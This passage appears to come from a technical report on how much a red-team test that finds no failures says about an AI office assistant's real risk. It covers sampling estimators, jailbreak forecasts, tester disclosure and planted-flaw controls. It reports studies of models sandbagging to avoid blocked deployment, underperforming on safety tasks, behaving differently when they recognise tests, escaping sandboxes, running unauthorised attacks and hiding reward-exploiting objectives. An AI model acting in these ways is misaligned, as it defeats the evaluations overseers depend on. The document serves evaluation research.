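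The weights are easy to calculate for simulated control systems. Delecki and colleagues show that the terms for the simulator and the controller cancel, because both behave the same way however the disturbances are chosen. Only the ratio of each disturbance's real probability to its test probability remains. The estimate is right on average as long as the test can produce every failure that could happen in use. But it can vary greatly from one test to the next when the test distribution $q$ is a poor choice, and the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions.

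If the test finds no failures, every term in the average is zero and so is the estimate, so the tester needs a bound instead. Suppose the test draws every failing input at least 50 times as often as users do. This is the earlier assumption linking test requests to real ones, with $c = 1/50$, except that it only has to hold for failing inputs. The failure rate among users is then at most one-fiftieth of the rate in the test. With 600 independent clean draws, the rate in the test is at most 0.50%, so the rate among users is at most 0.01%. A tester drawing at random from real use would need nearly 30,000 clean draws to support the same claim.

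This would help the company a great deal if anyone could show that the factor of 50 holds. It can't hold for all inputs, because the probabilities of all inputs add up to 1 both in the test and in real use. The test has to draw most ordinary requests less often than users send them, so the testers must already know which requests could fail. If they miss even one kind, the bound can be wrong. For example, if one real request in 1,000 makes the model leak a salary from a forwarded thread, and none of the 60 templates resembles such a request, the real leak rate is at least 0.1%, ten times the supposed limit.

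### Why the ratio is unknown for text

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the testers can calculate the ratio of each input's probability in real use to its probability under the testing method. Wu and Hilton could calculate these ratios in their experiments because they drew each input's tokens independently from a list with known probabilities. The office assistant's testers can calculate neither probability. Nobody knows the chance that a person writing templates would produce a particular sentence. The company's logs contain real requests, but most long messages occur only once, so counting them doesn't give useful probabilities.

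The company could train one language model on its logs to estimate $p$ and use another to write the attacks, so it would know $q$ exactly. But the estimate of $p$ would be sensitive to small errors. A model that understates the probability of every token by 8% is wrong by a factor of about 65 over a 50-token request, which more than cancels the advantage of 50. The errors may be largest on unusual requests, where undetected failures are most likely.

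Bayesian safety validation, another engineering method, depends on the same probability model. It fits a statistical model to the runs so far, much as Part-X does, and predicts the chance of failure at untested inputs. It chooses the next test where that prediction is uncertain or near the apparent boundary between safe and failing inputs. It then estimates the overall failure rate by weighting the predictions by how often each input occurs in use. The method works best when a few numbers describe an input and similar inputs behave similarly, so it is a poor fit for text.

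### Importance sampling over responses

The ratio can be calculated when the prompt stays fixed and only the response varies. A language model calculates a probability for each token it writes, so anyone with access to its weights can calculate the probability of a whole response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this to estimate how often a model answers a given request harmfully. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. They then sampled responses from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one.

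The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

The same researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With sampling, at least one of the 10,000 responses was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful, so with 10,000 responses per request, even rare false alarms could inflate the higher figures.

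For the office assistant, testers could fix one email from an outsider asking for the payroll file and estimate the chance that a single response leaks it. If the company rents its model through an outside service, it may not have the access this requires. The estimate also applies only to that email, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

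If none of the unsafe version's responses is harmful, the method returns zero. The original model may almost never fail on this prompt, or it may fail in different ways from the unsafe version. The zero is stronger evidence that the original model rarely fails on this prompt if the unsafe version readily produces the relevant failure on other prompts.

### Estimating outputs that no one has seen

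Importance sampling returns zero unless it finds at least one failure. Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability of an output without producing it. They use a hash function to illustrate why this should be possible. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate because the function behaves as if it picked outputs at random.

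The researchers used three small models with one, two and four layers. For each, they estimated the probability that random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. The true probabilities, which they measured using about 4.3 billion random inputs, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests four methods for estimating how likely a model is to produce a rare target token. Two use importance sampling, and the other two extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The better extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the activations for $n$ ordinary inputs and splits each activation into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the resulting $n^2$ artificial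 activations would produce the target token. With 65,000 real inputs, there are over four billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, and the estimate is biased when they don't.

Importance sampling performed best. On the four-layer model, its best version had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 2.16 for the better extrapolation method and 2.62 for guessing the same best-fitting probability every time. A method that underestimated every probability by a factor of about 3.8 would also have a loss of 1.48. These results make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because the researchers first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a company testing its assistant would not have. The adjustment also replaced estimates of zero with a positive number.

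*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition returned positive estimates that tended to be too high. The paper proposed a third approach, which splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, six thresholds give a probability of one in a million. The method scores each activation by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice, discards the activations that miss the threshold, and samples new ones near the rest.

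These estimates were closer to the truth overall but more scattered from token to token. The new method did as well as or better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but worse when underestimates counted much more. For a company relying on a test that found no failure, an underestimate is usually the more dangerous error.

Neither method is ready to estimate something like the office assistant's leak rate. Both sets of experiments used tiny models, artificial inputs and single-token failures. A leak takes many tokens and usually several actions. Wu and Hilton suggest one could reduce a complicated failure to a single token by having another model judge the output and end its answer with "yes" if the failure occurred, but they didn't test this.

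### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask what the most dangerous prompt in a large deployment will look like, given a much smaller test. They begin with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that for large $n$

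$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, for a tenfold increase in prompts. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a quarter, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about $10^{-4.5}$, and the worst of 100,000 about $10^{-3.4}$, or one in 2,400. The assistant would almost certainly have refused every prompt in the test that produced these forecasts.

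The researchers tested such forecasts on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using two Claude models from Anthropic and their untuned base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Some of those misses may have involved probabilities too small to matter.

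The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, that the largest probabilities follow the formula, and that the test is large enough to reveal the pattern. It doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to earlier replies. To measure tiny probabilities with little computation, the researchers mostly calculated the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence or keyword. For the office assistant, testers could calculate the chance that it would produce a command sending the payroll file to a given outside address, but this would miss leaks in any other form.

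The 600 visible responses in the invented report aren't enough for such a forecast. With one safe response per prompt, each prompt's observed elicitation probability is zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so there is nothing to fit. The company would have to calculate token probabilities for the same prompts or estimate each prompt's risk by importance sampling.

### Forecasting repeated attempts

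An attacker may also send the same request again and again. SABER, which Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predicts how many requests will succeed at least once in $N$ tries from a test with fewer tries. It assumes that each request has its own fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the expected success rate is then about

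$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When the testers have already measured the rate for $n$ tries, a simpler version usually works better:

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 40% of requests succeed within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.3, this predicts that about 70% will succeed within 1,000.

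Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation had an average error of 12.04 points. It took each request's observed success rate as exact, so it treated a request that failed all 100 times as one that would never succeed.

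That accuracy was measured on attacks that already worked. In all 12 combinations, between 72% and 100% of requests succeeded within 1,000 tries. When no try succeeds on any request, SABER's fitting procedure pushes $\alpha$ towards zero, so it predicts a success rate close to zero for any number of tries. SABER avoids this mistake for individual requests with no successes, but makes it when the whole test has none. The exact upper bound is safer because it allows for failures that the test was too small to show.

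Another problem with the invented report is that each prompt got only one try, and a one-try success rate can't predict the rate for many tries. Suppose the chance of success per try averages 0.5% across prompts. Many distributions of that chance have this average and fit one-try results equally well. If it follows a beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.995$, about 4% of prompts are expected to succeed within 1,000 tries. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 199$, the expected share is about 83%.

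The beta distribution also assumes that every request can eventually succeed, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as $N$ grows, however slowly. If the assistant has a filter that reliably blocks some requests, a forecast for a very large number of tries will be too pessimistic. The forecast may be too optimistic about an attacker who learns from each refusal, because it assumes that all tries at a request are independent.

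The table sets out how much of each method a company could use on the office assistant.

| Method | What transfers | What needs changing | What does not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | A step-by-step search that rewards failures and likely inputs | The likelihood has to come from real requests, not the model under test | The claim that the failure found is the most likely one in use |
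| Importance sampling | Estimating how often one prompt causes a failure | Testers need the model's token probabilities and an unsafe version that fails in similar ways | Turning results on handwritten prompts into a failure rate among users |
| Bayesian safety validation | Running the next test where the outcome is most uncertain | Testers have to describe prompts with a few useful numbers | Predicting that a prompt is safe because similar ones were |
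| Low-probability estimation | Using internal activations to detect near misses | The methods have to handle realistic inputs and long outputs | The accuracy measured on tiny models |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Predicting the worst prompt from the riskiest ones in a test | Testers have to measure each prompt's hidden risk, on prompts like those in use | A forecast from 600 visible safe responses |
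| SABER | Predicting the effect of more tries from a smaller number | Each prompt needs many tries, and some have to succeed | A forecast from zero successes, or for an attacker who adapts |

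## Checking effort, access and whether the model recognised the test

The logs of the three campaigns show what each expert sent, but not how long they worked, what they could see, or whether the assistant recognised that it was being tested. Any of these could explain why a test finds no failure.

A short time limit can be enough to make a test find no failure. The UK's AISI spent five months building a simulated company network, meant as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes and put the upper bound on the success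 rate at 22%. That bound would be correct for five-hour runs but far too low for an attacker who could let the model run overnight.

### What the testers should disclose

| What the report should state | What a reader can't conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Hours worked | That an attacker with a day or a week would fail |
| Money spent on running models | That a successful attack would cost more than a given sum |
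| Number and skill of testers | That specialists would fail, or that several people failed independently |
| Attempts per goal | That persistence wouldn't work |
| Which AI attackers the testers used, if any | That an automated attack would fail |
| Access to weights or reasoning | That the refusals weren't near misses, or that the model didn't recognise the test |
| Filters on or off | Whether the model or its filters prevented the failures |
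| Whether anyone retrained the model to comply | That the model lacks an ability and doesn't merely decline to use it |

The invented report covers very little of this. It gives the number of experts and shows that each of the 600 prompts got one try.

Testers often limit time and money because large tests are expensive. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find flaws in the business logic of real software. It normally allows 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, and even with those limits one run of the whole benchmark can cost $7,920. In a smaller experiment with larger limits, eight of 139 attempts succeeded. Three of the eight took more than 20 minutes and more than $5, so they would not have succeeded under the usual limits. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved even with the larger limits, because the agents searched for longer without setting up the conditions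 that the flaw required.

More attempts also stop helping at some point, which depends on the target. With ten attempts per goal, the attack in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reached every goal on Qwen3 8B and 96% of goals on Llama 3.1 70B, and doubling the attempts added little. More robust models took more attempts. When a search finds some failures, testers can plot successes against attempts and see whether the curve has levelled off. After a clean result, the curve is flat at zero throughout, so testers can't use it to tell whether a few more attempts, or many more, would have found a failure.

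The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort when some testers are people and others are programs. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people worked for about 45 minutes each, just under 15 hours in total, and made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded. *AMT-X* (2026) describes an automated attack that cost about $0.067 per attempt, so 82 attempts would cost about $5.50. We can't compare the success rates because the tasks were different.

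Attackers' skill also varies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that entrants in open hacking competitions range from experts to beginners, and that beginners may submit most of the attacks. Averaging over all entrants would understate what a good attacker can do. If the office assistant's three "experts" were employees with an afternoon's training, we would learn little from their failure about whether a professional would succeed.

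The same goes for AI attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) found that automated attackers succeeded more often when they could query the target more times. In one setting, a model trained to attack also did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries. A company that reports using AI attackers should name the attacking model and state how many queries that model made. The company should also check that the model actually attempted attacks, because an ordinary assistant may refuse to write harmful prompts.

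*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) suggests a convenient way to report this. It fixes a budget of strategies and turns per strategy, then estimates the probability that an attacker succeeds within that budget. For the office assistant, the company could write that none of the three experts succeeded within 150 messages each, which is much more informative than saying the assistant withstood expert attack.

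### Filters, tools and access

Filters can change which model responds to a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. A tester who asked Fable 5.2 for an exploit and got a harmless reply may have been testing Opus 4.8. That result is relevant to Fable's users but not to people with access to Mythos. Anthropic recommends documenting the test configuration, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

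Refusals create a similar problem for claims about ability. GPT-6 Astra refused in all 20 of its scheduled attempts in the experiment with larger budgets, and *Discovery or Memorization?* left it unranked instead of giving it a score of zero. Testers would need a version of the model retrained to comply to find out whether it could do the tasks. If they don't have one, they can count every refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper limit on the model's success rate.

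Poor tools can also hide what a model can do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of trials in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology tasks. The teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to particular products and tools, and not necessarily to the model. A team with working tools might have got further.

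We have few measurements of how much access changes a result. In the experiments by Kapoor and colleagues described earlier, testers who could see token probabilities chose templates that were 2.6 to 7.4 times as successful as random ones. Outside assessors now sometimes get much more access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they can see, including training checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and they can also question staff. None of the announcements includes a measurement of how much this access helps, so its benefit is plausible but undemonstrated.

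The terms do show what good disclosure looks like. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states the pilot's scope and six-week limit in advance. One claim Apollo will examine is that strong evaluations and red teaming don't get the models to subvert their developers' intentions, which is itself based on tests that found no failure.

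### Unable, not drawn out, or aware of the test

Suppose testers ask the office assistant 50 times to work out a colleague's salary from several budget files, and it never does. It may be unable to do the calculation. It may be able to, but only if it has a better prompt or more time, or if its training to refuse is removed. Or it may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently as a result. The transcripts could look the same in all three cases.

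If better prompts, longer runs or retraining get the assistant to reveal the salary, it had the ability and the first test failed to draw it out. If none of these methods works on the assistant, but they do work on models known to have the ability, it becomes more likely that the assistant lacks it. But a better prompt may not help if the assistant recognises tests, because the new prompt is also part of a test.

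Unlike the braking controller, a language model can respond to signs that a situation is artificial, so being tested can affect how it behaves. If a simulator gives the controller the same speeds and distances that a road would, the controller brakes just as it would on the road, unless someone has programmed it to do otherwise. Engineers have to ask whether their simulation is accurate, but they don't normally have to ask whether the controller can detect it.

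This can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a test in which the company's o3 model answers questions after learning that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as blocking its deployment. At the end of a training stage aimed at capabilities, o3 deliberately did badly in 1.7% of samples, and the released version did so in 10.8%. Reasoning about evaluation increased during that stage when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would.

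Even if testers could show that a model didn't recognise a test, its score might also be below what it can do for other reasons. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra coding tasks that differed only in whether they were presented as safety research or capabilities research. As thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. The researcher Marcus Williams said there was no evidence of a strategy, and suggested that the model treated the tasks as suspicious but worked badly on them instead of refusing.

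### How often models recognise tests

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported how often o3 recognised alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During a stage of reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, the share of samples in which o3's written reasoning identified an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya explain that this stage included no training on alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model hadn't started to mention alignment tests everywhere.

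More recent models show more signs of recognising tests. Anthropic has a judge score each transcript from its automated behavioural audits, using evidence from inside the model. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means the evidence connects recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that model showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

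These percentages come from different tests and definitions, so we can't use them to rank companies. Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test is also not enough. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Internal evidence alone suggested awareness in 6.5% of turns, the model's words alone did so in 0.8%, and both did in 0.3%. The model therefore voiced awareness in only about one in seven of the turns that showed clear signs of it.

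### Whether recognition changes what models do

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, then added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work with one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a separate task that had flawed scoring but wasn't designed as a trap.

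Ray, Srivastava and colleagues told ten older models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed their rules more often when told they might be monitored. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. But being monitored isn't the same as being tested, since a company may also monitor real use.

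Other results suggest a smaller effect. Anthropic suppressed signals of evaluation awareness inside Claude Opus 4.6. According to the passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. A fuller quotation in a forum thread by Ivanov shows that suppressing one signal caused most of the change. With that signal suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 normally did, but less than Sonnet 4.5.

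Even that modest effect is hard to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that changing a model's awareness signals may also change the signals that control refusal, so the model might misbehave more because the researchers weakened its refusals directly. Null results can also mislead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) altered awareness signals in models responding to 1,000 prompts, but the judge's scores were close to zero before any change, which left almost no room to detect a decrease.

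Recognition can also make models behave worse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved both in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real coding sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

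The purpose the models attributed to the test seems to have mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. But the cases where the purpose was clear may also have been easier, and Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could match test and real cases only approximately.

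*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers a possible reason for such errors. In its experiments, training models to be more eager to please also made them better at detecting cues that they are being evaluated. Such a model might misbehave because the test seems to call for it, and the test would then overstate the danger.

Outside testers face the same ambiguity. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI named the model's possible awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. The model may have attacked more freely because nothing seemed real, or held back because it suspected a test. AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt such attacks outside a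 simulation.

A fall in misbehaviour is also hard to explain. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a sandbox, a restricted environment, which it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks required the models to escape it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of tasks, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 also expresses more suspicion that it is being tested, so recognising the test could explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it. Opus 5.5 had nearly the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1 in the behavioural audits, yet it used outside credentials or files in only 3.3% of tasks.

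cheema's complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but not how much its behaviour changes, or in which direction. The evidence from other models can't fill that gap, because the effect varied with the model and with what the test seemed to measure.

### Adjusting the bound for the office assistant

The company can still calculate how bad recognition could make things. Let $w$ be the share of test prompts that the assistant recognises as tests, and suppose it never leaks on those. If its leak rate on the remaining prompts is $f$, its average rate in the test is $(1-w)f$. The 600 clean prompts limit that average to 0.50%, so

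$$f \le \frac{0.50\%}{1-w}.$$

Suppose the company gives reviewers access to the assistant's reasoning and internal signals, and they find signs that it recognised the test in 480 of the 600 attempts. Then $w$ is 0.8 and the bound rises to 2.5%, assuming independent prompts and a perfect judge. If the reviewers missed some cases and the true share was 95%, the bound would be about 10%. If the assistant recognised every prompt, the test would give no bound.

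The formula also assumes that recognition doesn't depend on how dangerous a prompt is. That may be false, because a blunt request for the payroll file probably looks more like a test than a request to forward an email thread does. If so, the 120 unrecognised prompts could be mostly harmless, and the assistant might leak more than 2.5% of the time on the others if it believed they were real.

A comparison with real use would avoid some of these assumptions. The company could find requests in its logs that resemble the test prompts and check whether the assistant handled them in the same way, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Leaks are much rarer than ignored warnings, so the company would need a lot of logs. Ruling out a leak rate above 0.5% would take 598 independent real requests of the relevant kind with no leaks, and people or a reliable judge would have to review every one.

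## Repeating the search on a model with a known flaw

A search that finds nothing supports the claim that a flaw is absent only if the search would probably have found a flaw that was there. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls this requirement severity. The thousand runs in which the car ahead never braked harder than 5 m/s² don't meet it at all, because the faulty controller was certain to pass them.

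Testers can measure the severity of an expert's campaign with a planted-flaw control, which means running the same search on a model known to have the flaw. We can't calculate severity from the campaign's logs. For the office assistant, the company could train a copy to send payroll data to any outsider whom the user describes as a payroll contractor. It would give this copy to some new experts and a copy without the flaw to others. Both groups need the same time, access, instructions and judge as in the original campaigns, and they mustn't know which copy they have or what the flaw is. Each expert can take part only once, since anyone who has found the flaw knows what to look for next time.

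### Two finding rates

The control measures two rates. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign finds the flaw in a model that has it, and $q_0$ the chance that it reports the flaw in a model that doesn't. Kaur shows that $n$ independent clean campaigns multiply the odds of the flaw by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, one clean campaign divides the odds by nine. Kaur calculates that the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed set when the worrying failure rate is one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that. But if $q_0$ is 0.85, one clean campaign cuts the odds only to two thirds of their previous value, and five together reduce them slightly less than one campaign did when $q_0$ was 0.1. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both 0.9, a clean campaign doesn't change the odds at all.

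A high attack success rate on flawed models doesn't by itself show how informative a clean result is. A red team might succeed against 90% of flawed models because it is skilled, because its judge flags harmless responses, or because its failure criterion is so broad that any model meets it. In the last two cases, the team would "succeed" just as often against sound models, so a clean result wouldn't show which kind of model it had tested.

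Kaur's rates are illustrative, not measured. She also overstates the difference in evidence between the two procedures when she puts it at two orders of magnitude. She measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds. A clean campaign provides 3.17 bits when $q_0$ is 0.1 and 0.58 bits when it is 0.85, a ratio of about five.

Both rates are per campaign, so a hundred linked messages count as one trial. A second trial needs a different person or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. If a company measured a finding rate of 60% per campaign but counted each of an expert's 100 messages as a separate trial, it would multiply the odds by $0.4^{100}$, or about $10^{-40}$, after one afternoon's work. Kaur thinks this miscounting is the most likely way to misuse her method in the tester's favour.

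### Three clean campaigns on the office assistant

Suppose ten experts each run a campaign on the flawed copy of the assistant, and six find the flaw. Another ten work on the sound copy, and none reports it. If we take $q_1$ as 0.6 and $q_0$ as zero, the three clean campaigns in the invented report multiply the odds of this flaw by $0.4^3 = 0.064$. Someone who had given the flaw a 50% chance should now give it 6%. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

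| Assumption | Finding rate per campaign | Odds multiplied by | Chance of the flaw, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control's rate applies to the real assistant | 60% | 0.064 | 6% |
| The real assistant recognises tests, which halves the rate | 30% | 0.34 | 26% |
| The true rate is at the low end of the 95% interval for 6 in 10 | 26% | 0.41 | 29% |
| The true rate is at the low end, and recognition halves it | 13% | 0.66 | 40% |

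When $q_0$ is zero, the multiplier is also the chance that all three campaigns would miss the flaw if it existed, so a reader who doesn't want to put odds on the flaw can use it directly. If the flaw existed, the campaigns had a 94% chance of finding it in the first row, which is a fairly severe test, and a 34% chance in the last row.

Using the low end of the interval is cautious. If we instead treat every value of $q_1$ as equally likely at first, update on the 6 successes in 10, and average the multiplier over the resulting distribution, we get a multiplier of 0.096 and a 9% chance of the flaw. A larger control would narrow the interval. With 60 successes in 100 campaigns, its low end would be 50%, and the chance of the flaw calculated from that low end would be 11%.

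Ten campaigns on the sound copy don't prove that $q_0$ is zero either. The interval for 0 in 10 goes up to 31%, and if $q_0$ were that high, the chance of the flaw would be 16%. This matters little for the office assistant, because a person can check any reported leak against the mail log, but it matters much more when testers report a suspicion they can't confirm.

The control also has to resemble the campaigns it is meant to calibrate. According to the logs, the first expert tried only two approaches. If the control's experts were more inventive, 60% is too high an estimate of that campaign's chance of finding the flaw. Leaving the campaign out of the calculation raises the probability that the model has the flaw from 6% to 14%.

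The formula treats the three campaigns as independent, which they may not be. If the experts work for the same firm and follow the same handbook, they will tend to miss the same things. The beta-binomial model that allowed for related prompts can do the same for campaigns. With a finding rate of 60% and a correlation of 0.5, three clean campaigns multiply the odds by 0.22, leaving an 18% chance that the flaw is present. With a correlation of 1, the second and third campaigns add no evidence, so the multiplier is 0.4 and the chance is 29%.

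The company can detect this dependence if it records who ran each control campaign. For example, the six successes might have come from two firms whose experts all found the flaw, and the four failures from a third whose experts all missed it. In that case the choice of firm matters more than the number of experts, and the company should find out which firm ran its original three campaigns.

### Experiments with planted flaws

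Several research groups have run such controls, usually to compare methods of auditing a model for hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective in a model and had four teams with different access investigate it blind. The model had learned to exploit errors in the program that scores responses during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For instance, it might add film recommendations to an answer because the scoring program favoured them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Because the teams had different access, we can't treat 3 in 4 as the rate at which any one procedure finds the objective. Even if they had all worked the same way, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from 19% to 99%.

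Automated investigators can repeat an audit many times. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes one from Anthropic that solved the same game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Even if the investigator never reported this objective in a sound model, one clean run would multiply the odds that a model has the objective by only 0.87, and one clean pooled run by 0.58. The investigator relied heavily on interpretability tools and a search of the training data, neither of which the office assistant's experts had.

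The finding rate also depends on how researchers plant the flaw. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from a different starting model and with partly different training. One search technique has the model continue a text that describes the assistant in the third person. This revealed information about the planted objective in 11.4% of samples from the original model, but the rate was close to zero in 100 samples from the rebuilt one. A company that had measured this technique on the original model would have greatly overestimated its chances of finding the flaw in the rebuilt one.

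*AuditBench* made this comparison on a larger scale, with 56 models. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and the researchers planted every behaviour in four ways. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

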